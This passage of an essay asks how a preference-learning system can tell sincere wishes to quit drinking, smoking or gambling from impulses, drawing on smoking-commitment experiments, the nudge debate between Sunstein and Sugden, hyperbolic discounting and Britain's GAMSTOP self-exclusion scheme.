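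Addicts may be sincere each time, even when they tell different audiences different things. A stronger test of whether people are just trying to impress others is whether they will give something up for a commitment that nobody else will hear about. A man who lives alone and secretly takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes him ill if he drinks, can't be trying to impress anyone.

One experiment comes fairly close to this test. In "Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is" (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman describe a savings account that a bank in the Philippines offered to smokers. Smokers could deposit money for six months and would lose it unless they then passed a urine test for nicotine. About 11 per cent of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test after six months than smokers who were not,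 and a surprise test at twelve months found a similar difference.

Both sides can use these figures. The account offers only the chance to lose money to someone who wants to go on smoking, so the people who signed up probably meant it when they said they wanted to quit. Caplan could answer that nearly nine in ten refused, although most smokers in surveys say they want to quit. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because some of those who refused may have wanted to quit as much as those who accepted, but had less hope of succeeding. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who always gives in to his addiction, would be foolish to bet on himself.

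A better test would remove the penalty for failure. Researchers could privately offer smokers a free treatment that reduces craving and count how many kept taking it. Someone who enjoys smoking and only pretends to regret it would stop taking the treatment. So would some people who disliked the side effects, but the researchers could ask about those. Using another approach, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in "Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?" (2005) that people likely to smoke reported being happier when American states and Canadian provinces raised cigarette taxes. Since a tax makes smoking more expensive, this result is easier to explain if many smokers want help to stop than if they simply prefer to smoke.

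The evidence therefore suggests that many people who say they want to quit do want to, but that surveys exaggerate how many. The proportion matters to a learner, because false claims of regret from willing users can make such claims much weaker evidence of a wish to quit. A desire can also be both respectable and sincere. A man may have picked up his wish to be sober from his neighbours' disapproval and now hold it wholeheartedly.

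Respectability may do more damage by affecting which desires people are asked about. A system might ask a man who buys strong cider every evening whether he wants to cut down, but recommend another Burgundy to a customer who drinks just as much. If it then acts on the answers, it will interfere mostly with the pleasures of people whose tastes its designers don't share. Asking everyone who drinks the same amount the same question would be fairer, and would also give the Burgundy drinker a chance to say he wants to stop.

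### The planner and the person who acts

Governments and employers face a version of the learner's problem when they "nudge" people, that is, steer their choices without forbidding anything. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In one of their examples, cafeteria customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. The manager has to put something there, so she may as well choose the food that customers would prefer if they made no mistakes.

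Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that there may be no true preference to find, because psychology gives no reason to believe in a rational inner agent who has already decided. Suppose a customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner, who has the customer's feelings but never reasons badly. He might still feel more like cake when he sees cake first. This involves no error of logic or fact, so correcting the customer's errors would not reveal which food the customer "really" prefers.

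Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman press a related question in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), about people whose plans and actions conflict. Economists often describe such people with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies everything that isn't immediate by a factor β below 1. Suppose that an evening's drinking gives Tom a pleasure of 10 and, the next morning, a hangover of −15, and that his β is 0.5. The day before, both are in the future:

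0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

So he plans to stay sober. In the evening the pleasure is immediate:

10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5

So he drinks. Economists who favour taxes on alcohol commonly judge his welfare by setting β at 1, which gives 10 − 15 = −5 and agrees with the plan. Rizzo and Whitman question this choice, because the two calculations show that Tom is inconsistent but not which evaluation is mistaken. He may be too impatient in the evening, or he may plan his evenings too coldly because he can't feel the appeal of company from a day away. Whitman had argued earlier that the harm goes both ways, since drinking gives the next morning's Tom a headache, while keeping to the plan deprives the evening's Tom of pleasure.

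This is a strong objection to treating the plan as the true preference merely because it is a plan. But reflective endorsement need not favour the plan. If Tom considers both evaluations and decides he would rather be a man who stays for another drink, he endorses the impulse and rejects the plan. Rizzo and Whitman's question then becomes the familiar one of when to ask Tom which he endorses.

In "Do People Really Want to Be Nudged Towards Healthy Lifestyles?" (2017), Sugden argues that supporters of nudging are too quick to treat any departure from a healthy plan as a failure of self-control that the person would acknowledge. A woman who says while eating pudding that she really should lose weight may be expressing mild regret that pudding is fattening. She needn't think she is making a mistake, or want the restaurant to do anything about it.

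In his reply, Sunstein (2018) distinguishes three kinds of cases. In the first, people already have a clear preference and need help to satisfy it, like a patient who wants to take his heart medicine and welcomes text message reminders. In the second, people have a self-control problem and want to overcome it. Sunstein thinks this group is large, because many people say they belong to it. In the third, people have no firm preference beforehand, or would be content with whatever the nudge produced. Sunstein accepts that "as judged by themselves" then gives no single answer, and he suggests looking directly at welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

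Sugden was not persuaded, and replied in the same journal that year. His doubt seems to hold for the people with self-control problems. Someone can admit to a weakness for pudding and still object to a stranger managing it for her. She may want to eat less without wanting the restaurant to hide the puddings, so a learner needs evidence of both preferences before it acts on her behalf. The patient's two preferences coincide, since he welcomes the messages themselves.

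### Can a system avoid taking sides?

A system that ignores what people endorse and gives them what they choose, as critics of paternalism may recommend, also takes sides between their desires. A betting app that sends a customer an offer at midnight, because its records show that he bets most then, favours his impulse to bet over his resolution to stop. The company profits from the impulse and has the money to study it closely, while no one with similar resources and motive supports the resolution. If he has asked the app to stop sending offers, it is hard to describe ignoring his request as respect for his choices.

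Britain's GAMSTOP scheme shows how a system can respect such a resolution without judging anyone's taste for gambling. People can bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for between six months and five years, and the sites must refuse them until that period ends. Contented gamblers never have to sign up, and those who do sign up needn't explain their values or pass a test of reflectiveness. Rizzo and Whitman could still ask why a man's decision to sign up should override his later wish to bet, but the answer no longer depends on an economist's choice of β, because the man himself chose which desire should prevail.

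This is actual endorsement, and it avoids much of the charge of elitism. Idealised endorsement is more open to that charge, because someone has to work out what a person would think under better conditions, and the observer's own values can affect the answer. In the true-self experiments, liberals and conservatives reached different conclusions from the same few sentences. They are unlikely to agree more about what a stranger would approve of after perfect reflection. Infante and colleagues' objection also applies mainly to idealised endorsement, because only those who idealise assume that a settled preference lies behind a person's mistakes.

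An idealised standard has an advantage with people who can't easily speak for themselves. A standard of actual endorsement favours people who have had the time, schooling and confidence to form opinions about themselves, whereas an idealised standard at least includes everyone in principle. Because it depends on what a person would conclude with no audience to please, it should also, in theory, discount opinions expressed only for show, although a learner would still have to start from what the person says in front of others.

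Designers can make actual endorsement favour reflective people less by making it easier to give. Many people who would never write about their values can press a button that says "stop showing me this", or answer a short question in their own language. Correcting a person's plain factual mistake before asking also adds little risk of elitism, since the person still gives the answer. The risk grows when the learner answers for them, and it is greatest when they have a desire that the learner's builders would be ashamed to have.
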